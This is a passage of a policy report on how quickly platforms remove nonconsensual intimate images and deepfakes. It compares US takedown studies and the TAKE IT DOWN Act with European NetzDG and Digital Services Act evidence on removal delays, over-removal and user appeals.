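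Her position is weaker still when the picture is synthetic, because she took no part in making it. In the earlier example, a man makes a fake nude from a colleague's holiday photo. If she took the holiday photo herself, she can argue that the fake copies it, and the argument is stronger the more of her photo remains in it. If a friend took the photo, any such claim belongs to the friend. She has no copyright in her own face. Without a claim of her own or the friend's permission, she cannot truthfully sign a notice.

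Even a valid notice can put a victim at risk. X sent the reporting woman's details to the accounts that had posted the pictures, and in a real case the abuser may run the account. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, describes how victims depend on platforms for evidence as well as for removal. Li says in Hindi's article that under the new federal law victims must still search for the pictures, report them, check on the result and start again when copies appear elsewhere.

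### Following 70,502 addresses

The audit covered one large company. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, tracked copyright notices about intimate images across the web, using the Lumen archive. The team searched for phrases such as "revenge porn" and "sextortion", then used a language model to discard irrelevant notices and sort the rest. That left 1,564 notices covering 70,502 web addresses. For four weeks in August and September 2024, software checked daily whether each page was still live and whether Google's search engine still listed it. Because some notices were already four weeks old, the records extend to 61 days after a report.

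The team could not watch every page for the full 61 days, so they used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical research. For each day after a report, it calculates what share of the pages still live and under observation survive that day. Multiplying the daily shares gives the proportion expected to last a given number of days. For example, if 98 per cent of live pages survived the first day and 98 per cent of the remainder survived the second, about 96 per cent would last 48 hours.

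Hosts had removed 4.02 per cent of the reported addresses after 48 hours and about 47 per cent after 61 days. However, 1,514 of the 1,564 notices were commercial and mostly concerned pirated work by sexual performers. Only 50 concerned private pictures, so the overall figures are a much better guide to how hosts handle reports of pirated pornography than to how they handle reports from victims of former partners.

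The first version of the paper, from September 2024, is also inconsistent about Google. Its abstract gives 11.7 days as the median time for Google to remove an address from its results, while its introduction gives 11.7 per cent as the share removed within 48 hours. Its results section gives different figures for both, a median of 11.37 days and a 48-hour share of 10.32 per cent. The latest version of *A Law of One's Own*, from February 2025, no longer uses 11.7 in its abstract and gives separate results for non-commercial requests, which are the better figures for victims of NCII.

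| | All notices, first version | Non-commercial requests, latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Gone from the host within 48 hours | 4.02% | 5.39% |
| Median time to removal by the host | not reached in 61 days | more than 45 days |
| Dropped from Google within 48 hours | 10.32% | more than half |

The host figures have a serious weakness because the notices went to Google, and the researchers had no record of whether anyone had also written to the sites. They assume that most people try the host first, which would make the true delays longer than those in the table. But some hosts may never have received a complaint, and in those cases a page that stays up for 45 days is not evidence that the host refused to remove it. The study provides good evidence of how long these pages stay up after a victim complains to Google, but weaker evidence of how hosts respond to copyright notices.

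Li and colleagues also collected more than 54,000 notices about intimate images from 2012 to 2024, covering over 85 million web addresses. About 2,000 of the notices were non-commercial, and those from the most recent two years named 3,521 different sites. Thirteen of these sites were in the top 20 by both number of notices and number of addresses. Twelve of the 13 ranked outside the 2,500 most visited sites in the country. The 13 are small compared with X, but each drew between 1.6 million and 55 million visits a month. Ten offered a way to send a copyright complaint, though the team could not tell whether anyone read the complaints.

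### Why X was fast and the small sites were slow

The two studies are consistent if hosts respond mainly to the risk of losing a lawsuit. X is an American company with known owners and money to pay a judgment, and it has to act on copyright notices to keep its protection from copyright liability. Section 230 shielded it from most claims over the same picture when it was reported as a privacy violation. Google is in a similar position on copyright, which may be why it dropped more than half of the non-commercial addresses from its results within two days. A small site with an anonymous operator abroad has much less to fear from an American court, and sexual pictures may be its whole business.

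Research on film piracy supports part of this explanation. *Movie Pirates of the Caribbean* (2018), a study of sites that host pirated video, found that three sites deleted over 75 per cent of reported videos within a month, while two others deleted under 30 per cent. The study suggests that larger sites may find legal threats harder to ignore. Location was a poor guide to compliance, since Romania hosted both the most and the least compliant site. Some operators abroad comply with American notices even though they could ignore them.

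Slow removal is also common beyond intimate images. *Who Watches the Watchmen* (2019), a study of web complaints, mostly about copyright, found that only 22 per cent of reported addresses were inactive after four weeks. Even with lawyers and automated systems for sending notices, film and music companies have not made the rest of the web respond as X did.

A search engine may be the only large company that someone whose picture is on one of these sites can ask for help. Google accepts requests to remove sexual images from its results, whether real or fake, and does not require a copyright claim, so a woman with no rights in a synthetic picture can still apply. Neither Michigan study measured how quickly Google acts on these requests. Even if Google agrees, the page stays online for anyone who has the address.

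## The US Take It Down Act and its 48-hour deadline

Until May 2026, no US federal law required a host to remove a fake nude because the woman in it objected. She needed a copyright claim, which she usually did not have. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) lets her demand removal because she appears in the picture, even if she does not own the copyright. The host has 48 hours from her request to take it down. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Hosts then had a year to prepare.

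A separate part of the Act makes it a crime to post such pictures. Publishing an intimate picture of an adult without consent, real or fake, carries up to two years in prison if the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum is three years if the picture shows a minor. In September 2026 a court sentenced James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted of the new crime, to 15 years. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, which helps explain why his sentence far exceeds the Act's maximum. His case doesn't show how hosts respond to removal requests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, uses civil penalties to enforce the hosts' duty to remove pictures.

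### Which services and pictures the Act covers

A "covered platform" is a website, online service or app that serves the public and meets one of two tests. Either it mainly provides a forum for material its users make, such as messages, videos, images and games, or it publishes or hosts NCII in the regular course of its business. The second test covers "revenge porn" sites whose owners choose the pictures themselves and could otherwise argue that they don't run a forum.

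Congress exempted broadband providers, email, and sites that consist mainly of material the operator has selected, where any comments are incidental. A newspaper with a comment section is therefore exempt, but a site that regularly publishes NCII can't use that exemption. The Act sets no minimum size, so a forum run by volunteers has the same 48-hour deadline as Facebook. The FTC can also enforce the Act against non-profit organisations, which are usually outside the agency's jurisdiction.

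Search engines fit the Act's definition of a covered platform less easily, because they index other people's pages and don't mainly provide a forum. Google may remove such content from its results under its own policy on sexual images, but a victim would be relying on the company to do so voluntarily.

The Act's removal duty covers more pictures than its criminal ban does. A prosecutor must show, among other things, that the picture is not a matter of public concern and that the person did not voluntarily expose what it shows in a public or commercial setting. The takedown provision has no such limits and applies to any intimate depiction of a person posted without that person's consent. For example, publishing a news photograph of a naked protester would probably not be a crime, but the protester could apparently demand its removal.

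The Act defines a "digital forgery" as a fake that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. The takedown section uses the broader term "intimate visual depiction", so it is unclear whether a host must also remove an obvious fake. That term does not cover pictures of people in bikinis or underwear, but Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who studies AI-generated abuse images, writes in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that she expects people to report them anyway.

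### The request and the clock

A valid request must be in writing and contain:

- the signature of the person shown, or of someone she has authorised
- enough information for the host to find the picture
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the host judge this
- contact details

A person requesting removal does not have to swear to anything, prove their identity or show that they own the picture. A host has little to check apart from the signature.

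Suppose the man from the earlier example posts his fake of a former colleague at 6 p.m. on a Friday. A friend tells her about it on Monday morning, and she sends a removal request at noon. The host must remove the picture as soon as possible, and no later than noon on Wednesday. If the host takes the full 48 hours, it complies with the law, but the picture has been up for 114 hours. If most of its audience arrived in the first 30 hours or so, they saw it before she knew it existed. The deadline also isn't demanding by the standards of large hosts, since X took only about 20 hours to act on the Michigan team's copyright notices.

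The 48-hour deadline starts only when the request is valid, and the Act does not require a host to tell the person who sent an invalid request what was missing. In its guide for businesses, the FTC advises hosts to accept requests from people without accounts, give each request a number, and tell the person who sent it that they have removed the picture or why they have not.

Within the same 48 hours, the host must make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". This requirement matters because X left up a second copy of a picture after removing the first in the Michigan team's trials. But the wording limits it, since a cropped copy is arguably not identical and a copy that nobody has noticed is arguably not known. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists "reasonable efforts" among the points that remain uncertain.

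The Act also contains no explicit stay-down duty, which would require hosts to keep a removed picture from being posted again. The FTC only suggests that hosts consider hash matching, which compares a fingerprint of each upload with a list of fingerprints from removed pictures. It also suggests they consider sharing the fingerprints with services that pass them to other hosts. If the man posts the same file again a week later, the clearest reading of the Act is that the woman must send another request.

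Generative models add to the victim's burden because the man can make forty different fakes from one holiday photo. None is an identical copy of another, so she has to identify each one separately. Pfefferkorn calls the burden on victims undeniable, but thinks their reports may be the only way for a host to know that a picture is NCII and not lawful pornography.

### Why deleting is the safe choice

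A host that fails to "reasonably comply" with the Act faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. A host that removes a lawful picture is immune from any claim over the removal if it acted in good faith, based on facts or circumstances that made unlawful posting apparent. The Act gives no such immunity to a host that investigates a request and mistakenly decides to leave the picture up.

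The Act also leaves out safeguards that copyright law has. Hosts do not have to tell uploaders about a removal or restore a picture they removed by mistake, and there is no counter-notice process. The Act has no penalty for false requests, while the DMCA has a weak one for deliberate lies.

In Spier and Van Loo's terms, a platform removes a post when the damages it expects to pay exceed the revenue *R* the post brings in. Let *q* be the chance that a request is justified, and *s* the chance that the FTC penalises the host for ignoring a justified one. The expected cost of leaving the post up is then at most *q* × *s* × $53,088. If *q* is 1 per cent and *s* is one in a thousand, that cost is about 53 cents. A host that earns 10 cents from the post would therefore save money by deleting it, even though the request is almost certainly unjustified. Paying someone to review the post for five minutes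 would cost more than either amount, so the cheapest policy is to delete without looking.

The formula also explains under-removal. For an anonymous operator abroad, *s* is close to zero, so the Act gives him almost no reason to remove anything. The penalty therefore pushes law-abiding hosts towards over-removal but hardly affects the sites that most need to remove material. The invented figures exaggerate over-removal by large hosts in one respect, because users who keep losing lawful posts eventually leave, and *R* doesn't include that loss.

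*The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live*, the law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, notes that the immunity "supports prompt action in close cases" and recommends taking it into account when writing review rules. The advice is legally sound, and it is some evidence for the mechanism the critics describe, but it doesn't show how often hosts have deleted lawful pictures.

### Enforcement since May 2026

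In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Alphabet, X, TikTok, Reddit, Discord and Apple, to remind them of their duties. On 19 May 2026 the FTC began enforcing the Act's takedown rules and opened a website for complaints about hosts that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make one. The Act doesn't give victims the right to sue a host, so a victim whose request fails can complain to the FTC but can't force it to act on the complaint.

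On 20 May the FTC announced that it had warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It objected to the lack of a process for requesting removal, not to the making of the pictures. In its template letter, published without the companies' names, the FTC wrote that staff had reason to believe each service was a covered platform, but that this was not a formal finding. It asked for a reply within 48 hours.

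The warnings apply a law about hosting to generation, which it may not cover. A nudify service with a public gallery clearly makes the pictures available. But if a service sends each picture only to the customer who ordered it, the victim may find nothing on the site to report, and even a working request form would not help her.

The FTC has said it is monitoring compliance and investigating violations. In September, its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited the public to complain but gave no figure for complaints received. In October, the FTC announced an event to explain the Act to librarians (*Understanding the Take It Down Act*, 2026). By early December, no lawsuit or settlement against a host under the Act's takedown provisions was publicly known.

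Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of cases isn't good evidence that the FTC is neglecting enforcement. But without cases, hosts have no ruling on what "reasonable efforts" means, or on how many late removals add up to a failure to comply reasonably. Pfefferkorn predicts that X and other companies close to the administration will face few consequences, while companies with weaker ties to it will rush to show that they are trying to comply.

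Criminal law has reached some sites that a removal request probably wouldn't. According to WilmerHale, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security obtained a warrant to seize two web domains used to publish fake intimate images. A seizure doesn't need the cooperation of the site operator, who can still register a new domain.

### Whether victims can find and use the forms

Victims need to be able to find a platform's reporting form to request removal. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the deadline, it had found some way to report a synthetic intimate image on every service except Apple's App Store. Apple didn't reply to Indicator's questions.

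The services' reporting forms differed. X had added an option that named the Act, and TikTok's web form accepted reports of sexual deepfakes whether or not the person shown had consented. Snapchat's in-app menus had no option for deepfakes. Bluesky, a social network, put them under "Adult content" and required an account to report them. Indicator found no form for people without an account on five of the 16 services, though two of those said they would add one on 19 May.

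That last gap is serious because a woman can appear in a fake on a service she has never joined. Even where a public form exists, she may struggle to find it. Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the official forms down the search results.

Indicator tested reporting forms in the week the duty began, but not whether anyone acted on a report. Meta told Indicator that it had already been complying for several months, but a company's own claim is much weaker evidence than an audit like the one in Michigan, which found a working nudity form and no removals.

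*Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026), a white paper from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared the reporting interfaces and policies of seven major platforms. It found that the platforms use inconsistent terms for NCII, so victims must work out which category their picture belongs to on each one. Most platforms also told victims little about what they had removed or whether they had penalised the person who posted it.

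The most important finding by Harlan and colleagues is that most platforms keep a reported picture visible while they review the report. They recommend presumptive removal, in which the host hides the picture as soon as someone reports it and decides afterwards. The Act allows this but doesn't require it, and its immunity covers "disabling of access" as well as removal. A host could hide the picture within minutes and use the rest of the 48 hours to check the request. However, every false report would also hide a picture immediately, at least for a day or two.

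### The argument that hosts will remove too much

Before Congress voted, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, and eleven other organisations, including CDT, wrote to the Senate about the problem of false requests. The EFF, which summarised its objections after the bill passed, argues that small sites will delete whatever people report because they can't investigate within 48 hours, and that larger ones may turn to automated filters, which often flag lawful material such as news and commentary. It would rather Congress enforced and improved existing laws, and notes that 48 states already have laws against distributing NCII. Courts can use those laws to punish a poster whom the police identify, but a conviction months later doesn't remove the image.

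EFF's further objection, that a host has no protection if it refuses a request it believes is dishonest, is slightly overstated. The duty applies only to valid requests, and the FTC can penalise only a failure to comply reasonably, so a host with good grounds for refusing has a defence. But few hosts would bother to make that defence to a regulator over a single post, with $53,088 at stake.

The objection about encryption is harder to answer. Congress exempted email but not private messaging, and the FTC lists messaging services among those the Act covers. A service with end-to-end encryption can't see what its users send, so it may receive removal requests it can't carry out. EFF fears that some services will abandon encryption. Services could instead argue that they can't reasonably be expected to remove what they can't see, or that a private message isn't "published". No court has decided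 either point.

Pfefferkorn describes the incentive as "remove first, ask questions never". She worries most about trans people, sex workers whose pictures are consensual, and political speech. A jealous former partner, or a stranger who disapproves of pornography, can sign a request in a performer's name, and the host has no sure way to tell that it is false. The performer loses income while the picture is down, and the Act gives her no procedure for getting it restored. On political speech, the critics quote the president, who told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too".

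She also questions whether the duty to find copies is constitutional. Federal law requires platforms to report child abuse images they come across, but it deliberately doesn't require them to search for any. One reason is that a search the government compels may count as a government search, which the Fourth Amendment restricts. Looking for known copies of a reported picture is much narrower than scanning everything, but it still requires platforms to search.

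EFF was writing in 2025 and Pfefferkorn on the day the duty began, so neither critic could cite an actual abusive request under the Act. They argue from the incentives it creates and from the history of copyright notices. YouTube's reviewers judged about 6 per cent of requests on its open copyright form to be abusive. A similar rate under the Act would not be surprising, since a Take It Down request is easier to fake and carries less risk for the sender.

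The comparison with copyright takedowns is limited, however, because much abuse of those takedowns aims to hide news articles or a rival's shop. A host that glances at a request under the Act can see that an article is not a nude. Abusive requests would get through against lawful sexual pictures, the material Pfefferkorn worries about, but they would work well against other material only if hosts deleted it without looking.

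Pfefferkorn asks platforms to publish the figures that would settle the matter, including the number of requests, the share accepted and rejected, the average time to takedown, the number of pictures later restored, and the names of companies that file requests for others. She expects filing for others to become a growth industry, as it did in copyright. The Act doesn't require any of this reporting. Most companies publish transparency reports once or twice a year, so a report on the first full half-year under the Act can't appear before 2027.

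### The case for speed

Victims need a short deadline because the harm from these pictures grows quickly and is hard to reverse. Anyone who sees a picture can save a copy that a takedown request can't remove. Despite her criticism, Pfefferkorn thinks the takedown duty could do a lot of good. Victims in her research feared that anyone who looked them up would find the picture, with consequences for their education, careers and relationships. Removal within two days shortens that exposure.

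Before the Act, hosts could also ignore a victim without penalty, and X's silence in the Michigan audit suggests that at least one did. In their study of how victims report abuse, Li and colleagues borrow the term "institutional betrayal" from research on the added harm people suffer when an institution they depend on fails them.

The victims' side also has the stronger argument about which mistake is worse, because a host can restore a lawful picture but can't make people forget an unlawful one. That argument depends on lawful pictures actually being restored, and the Act is weakest here because it gives people no right to object after a removal. Congress could add that right, along with a penalty for lying, without changing the 48-hour deadline or delaying any removal. The DMCA's procedure would be a poor model because it exposes people's contact details to their opponents, but a host could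 hear both sides without revealing either to the other.

The dispute over the deadline itself is narrower. A host can remove an obviously sexual picture within minutes when someone credibly says it shows her. Cases are harder when the uploader claims that she agreed, but another week might not resolve them, since the host usually has only two conflicting accounts. A longer deadline would mostly help small hosts whose only moderator is unavailable.

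### The NO FAKES Act

The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act, a bill before the Senate, would extend takedown from intimate pictures to fakes of a person's voice or likeness in general. It would create a federal intellectual property right in both (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

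If people had an intellectual property right in their own likeness, a woman could act against a fake of herself even without owning its copyright. The right would also cover fakes that the Take It Down Act leaves out, such as a cloned singing voice or an invented endorsement. Because Section 230 doesn't shield hosts from intellectual property claims, people could probably sue a host directly instead of waiting for the FTC.

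The wider scope makes over-removal a bigger problem. A nonconsensual intimate fake has almost no value to anyone else, so a host that removes too many reported nudes does limited damage to public debate. Fakes of a politician's voice include satire as well as fraud, and a host can't tell them apart by checking for consent, since people seldom agree to be parodied. Several senators raised free speech concerns before the committee voted, but thought they could resolve them before a full Senate vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

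The committee approved the NO FAKES Act unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried to pass it in the full Senate, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it on his own (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). Cruz had introduced the Take It Down Act in January 2025. If the NO FAKES Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

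## Removal speed and wrongful removal in Europe

The Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline was new to American hosts, but Germany had set a stricter one in 2017. The European Union has since replaced the German rule with a law that sets no fixed deadline and gives users more ways to object. That law also makes platforms publish records of what they remove, so Europe has unusually good evidence on how long unlawful posts stay up and how often hosts reverse their decisions. Most of this evidence covers unlawful posts of every kind, from pirated songs to hate speech, and few figures separate out synthetic media.

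### From a 24-hour deadline to "timely" action

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and other illegal posts within seven days. It applied to posts that violated listed parts of the criminal code, such as the bans on Nazi symbols, incitement and defamation. A network that systematically failed to comply risked a fine of up to €50 million, according to Leuzinger in an article for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. Austria adopted similar deadlines.

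In 2020, France's parliament passed the Avia law, which gave platforms the same 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts. The Constitutional Council struck down the deadline on 18 June, before the law took effect, as a violation of freedom of expression. According to *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the Council reasoned that it is often not obvious whether a post is unlawful, that this is for the competent authorities to assess, and that the deadline left platforms no time to wait for a judge.

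Suppose a user reports a comment that accuses a mayor of taking bribes. The comment may be lawful if the accusation is true. A court would hear evidence before deciding, but a platform with 24 hours to decide and a possible penalty would have to guess. The Council's objection is weaker against a deadline for intimate images, because the host mainly needs to know whether the person shown objects. Lewis (2023) argues in a law review article that French constitutional theory protects speech more broadly than German theory does, which may help explain why the deadline was struck down in France but remained in force in Germany.

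The EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023 and for the rest in February 2024. It has four main rules on removal:

- A host that learns of illegal material must remove it "expeditiously" to keep its protection from liability, and must decide on notices "in a timely manner".
- A host that removes a post or restricts an account must give the user its reasons and explain how to appeal.
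- A platform must consider complaints about its decisions, and a user who is still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body or to court.
- After a warning, a platform must suspend users who often post manifestly illegal material, and must stop processing notices from people who often send manifestly unfounded ones.

Uploaders therefore get the explanation and the appeal that Congress left out of the Take It Down Act. The rule on bad notices, which also has no equivalent in that Act, is narrow. Its wording, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, covers only people who "frequently" send such notices. A jealous former partner who sends one false report is not covered, and a group like the one that allegedly ran 65 Google accounts could spread its notices across them.

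The European Commission enforces the Act against platforms and search engines that reach a tenth of the EU's population each month, and national authorities handle the rest. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission's list includes three pornography sites, and in August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and, as a search engine, ChatGPT. A national regulator would handle a small forum that trades in fake nudes.

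### How long unlawful posts stayed up

Platforms file their reasons for each removal in a public database, along with the dates of the post and its removal. Truong and colleagues selected the 2024 records in which five platforms cited illegality as the reason, about 512,000 in all. They left out X because its records showed suspicious patterns.

To summarise each platform's delays, they fitted a curve:

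P(t) = e^(−t/τ)

Here P(t) is the share of posts still online *t* days after posting, *e* is about 2.718, and τ (tau) is the mean number of days a post stays online. The curve assumes that a post's chance of being removed on any given day is the same however long it has been up. On Facebook τ is about 31 days, so P(7) = e^(−7/31), or about 0.80. Of 1,000 unlawful posts that Facebook eventually removed, about 800 would still have been online after a week, and about half after three weeks.

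| Platform | Removals studied | Mean time from posting to removal | Still up after a week, by the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 31% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 80% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 92% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 95% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 98% |

The gap in removal speed between TikTok and YouTube comes largely from the kinds of content each removed. About 92 per cent of YouTube's records concern copyright, where a rights holder may complain about a video that has been up for years. Removal times for hate speech are close, at 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. TikTok took a mean of one day to remove content for child endangerment and 54 days for fraud.

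TikTok took a mean of six days to remove non-consensual intimate images, across 12,271 removals. Based on the curve, about 81 per cent of these images would still have been up after 30 hours, the time to peak audience that the Michigan team cited.

The true delays could be longer or shorter than these estimates. They could be longer because the database omits posts that platforms never removed. Truong and colleagues also call their estimates optimistic because the curve understates how many posts stay up for a very long time. The delays could be shorter because the sample covers only posts removed as illegal, which are less than 1 per cent of removals. Platforms remove nearly everything else for breaking their own rules, so the sample would leave out a fake nude that TikTok deleted within minutes under its nudity rules. Platforms can enforce their own rules without any legal assessment, and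 the posts they call illegal may be the harder and slower cases.

### What delay does to the audience

Leaving illegal posts online to see how far they spread would be unethical, so Truong and colleagues simulated a social network of about 10,000 accounts, joined by 1.8 million follower links taken from Twitter data. At each step an account posts something new, reshares something from its feed or does nothing, and it is more likely to reshare posts that are appealing, recent and popular. About 1 per cent of new posts are illegal. Each illegal post has a fixed chance of removal at every step, set so that the mean lifetime is τ. A removed post disappears from every feed. The team ran the model 70 times with no removal and 70 times for each value of τ, from two hours to 739 days.

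In the model, when illegal content had a mean lifetime under about nine hours, removal cut its share of people's feeds, its views and the number of people who saw it by 95 to 100 per cent. With a mean lifetime of one day, removal cut views and reach by only about 60 per cent, and beyond about 46 days it had no effect. TikTok and Facebook fall within the range where removal has some effect, while Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube fall outside it.

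If the mean, τ, is nine hours, the curve implies that 37 per cent of posts stay up for more than nine hours and 7 per cent for more than a day. A platform could therefore miss a nine-hour deadline in more than a third of cases and still get the full benefit in the simulation.

The steep loss over the first day or two is more credible than the exact thresholds. In the model, illegal posts are as appealing as lawful ones. If they are actually more appealing, delay does more harm than the simulation suggests. Accounts in the model also see only what the people they follow have shared, whereas TikTok shows its users many posts from strangers.

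The 46-day limit depends on old posts dropping out of feeds. On YouTube, people find old videos by searching, so a late removal can still prevent many views. The simulation also counts all viewers equally, so it gives no extra weight to a late removal that keeps a woman's next employer from seeing a fake nude of her.

### Why a deadline that starts at the notice misses most of the delay

The German deadline ran from the complaint, as the American one does, and platforms already deal with complaints fairly quickly. In their 2024 reports under the DSA, most platforms reported a median of less than 24 hours from notice to action. In national reports for Germany and Austria in 2022, they reported removing 80 per cent of illegal content within 24 hours. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay recorded in the database occurs before anyone flags the post.

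If Facebook takes one day to act on a notice, an average unlawful post would be up for 30 days before the notice and one day after it. A three-hour deadline, like the one India has adopted, would cut the mean from 31 days to a little over 30, or by about 3 per cent. Getting near nine hours would require someone to find the post on the day it appeared. This estimate is rough because the reported medians cover notices of all kinds, while the 31 days cover only posts that Facebook called illegal, but no plausible correction would make the delay after notice longer than the delay before it.

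This is awkward for any law that relies on victims to report. Truong and colleagues suggest more use of trusted flaggers, people or organisations with a record of accurate reports, who would concentrate on the most urgent cases. They also want platforms to remove only obvious cases at once and to reduce the visibility of doubtful ones during review. Reducing visibility would limit the audience while the platform decides, but only after someone has noticed the post.

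Outsiders can't measure the two stages directly because the database records the dates of posting and removal but not the date of the notice. It also lacks view counts and any way to link several posts to one repeat offender. Each platform chooses its own labels, so the same post may be labelled illegal on one and a breach of house rules on another.

The gap is widest for X. Truong and colleagues could not use X's records at all, and the Michigan researchers' nudity reports to X got no response. The Commission has also taken action against X over its AI model, Grok. On 2 December 2026 the Commission discussed the database with the largest platforms and national regulators at its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*. Truong and colleagues ask only that platforms record when they first detected a post or heard about it.

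### How much deleted material was lawful

Faster removal has a downside if hosts achieve it by deleting lawful posts. The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024) tried to estimate what share of the comments that disappear are lawful. In June and July 2023, software monitored 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to politicians and news media in Germany, France and Sweden. It checked the comments every eight or ten minutes for two weeks in each country. Of 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 disappeared. Lawyers from each country then judged random samples of these against national speech law.

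| | Facebook: comments that disappeared | Facebook: lawful share of those | YouTube: comments that disappeared | YouTube: lawful share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4.07% | 94.6% |

The think tank's own numbers give little support to its suggestion that fear of NetzDG fines could explain why the lawful share is highest in Germany. On Facebook, comments disappeared twice as often in France as in Germany, although France had no such deadline in force. An earlier study of five Danish media pages on Facebook, which used much the same method, judged 1.1 per cent of the missing comments illegal. The share was the same on German YouTube, although Denmark had no NetzDG.

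The greater weakness is that the software could detect that a comment had disappeared but not whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted it. If someone deletes their own lawful comment because of a typo, it is counted among the lawful comments removed. The think tank points out that Meta reported finding 88.8 to 94.8 per cent of the material it acted on by itself. But that figure covers only material Meta acted on, so it doesn't show how many comments their authors deleted.

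The "lawful" category is also broad, because the lawyers applied only laws on speech and so counted spam as lawful. One example in the report is an offer to donate €850,000 to a trustworthy stranger, which a host can delete without making a mistake. More troublingly, over 56 per cent of the missing comments, on average, were ordinary opinions that attacked no one, though commenters must have deleted some of these themselves. The study excluded intimate images and child abuse material, so it is poor evidence about the removal of fake nudes.

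Alkiviadou (2025), a researcher at the same think tank, objects more broadly in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights* that NetzDG and the DSA hand decisions about speech to private companies. Platforms were making most of those decisions anyway. According to the Commission, 99 per cent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law (Agence Europe). A host is generally free to delete a lawful comment that breaks its rules, so the share of deleted comments that were lawful doesn't measure how often a host misapplied those rules; appeals come closer to measuring that.

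### What happens when users appeal

In the DSA's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, puts the total at nearly 50 million reversals, covering removals, suspended accounts and reduced visibility. The 30 per cent is not an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people choose which decisions to appeal and most who lose a post never do. Still, the platforms conceded that a large number of their decisions were wrong, or at least not worth defending.

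A user whose complaint to the platform fails can go to one of eleven certified dispute bodies. The user pays nothing, the platform pays regardless of who wins, and the decision is not binding. Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, has the largest published caseload. It asks the platform for the disputed material and may find for the user by default if none arrives within 30 days. It did so in 72 per cent of its more than 10,200 decisions, according to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026).

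A default decision is no evidence about the post itself. In the 2,900 or so disputes where staff did see the material, they overturned the platform 59 per cent of the time:

- Where the platform had removed a post, they overturned 52 per cent of nearly 600 decisions.
- Where it had left up a post that someone had reported, they overturned 63 per cent of more than 2,100 decisions.

Both kinds of error are therefore common among the cases people bring. The centre sided with the user in 111 of 229 cases about removals under the rules on nudity and sexual activity. One case concerned a Czech photographer's artistic nude, which Meta had removed from Facebook although the nipples were blurred, as its rules require. The photographer went to the centre in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. The centre takes 65 days on average to decide, which may be tolerable for an artist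 but is far too slow for someone who wants a fake nude taken down.

Newer figures are higher. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports that the centre received 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026 and overturned 74 per cent of the decisions it could review. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the centre found against the platform in 86 per cent of more than 1,000 disputes over suspected scams left online. A growing share of such cases would raise the overall rate even if platforms' decisions had not become worse.

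User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found 84.4 per cent of platform decisions unjustified in 2025, a figure that includes defaults. In cases with a substantive legal review, the figure was 72.1 per cent, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, two of whom work for User Rights. In 35.8 per cent of completed cases, the platform conceded as soon as User Rights contacted it, which suggests that platforms had not reviewed those users' first appeals carefully.

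Users who win a dispute often see no change. According to Eder and colleagues, TikTok ended up handling content as the dispute body User Rights recommended in close to 90 per cent of cases, and Meta in about 13 per cent. Fewer than 7 per cent of people with a complaint about Meta's platforms got the result they wanted. Google has mostly avoided review. Appeals Centre Europe asked it for more than 850 pieces of content in the year to September 2026 and received two.

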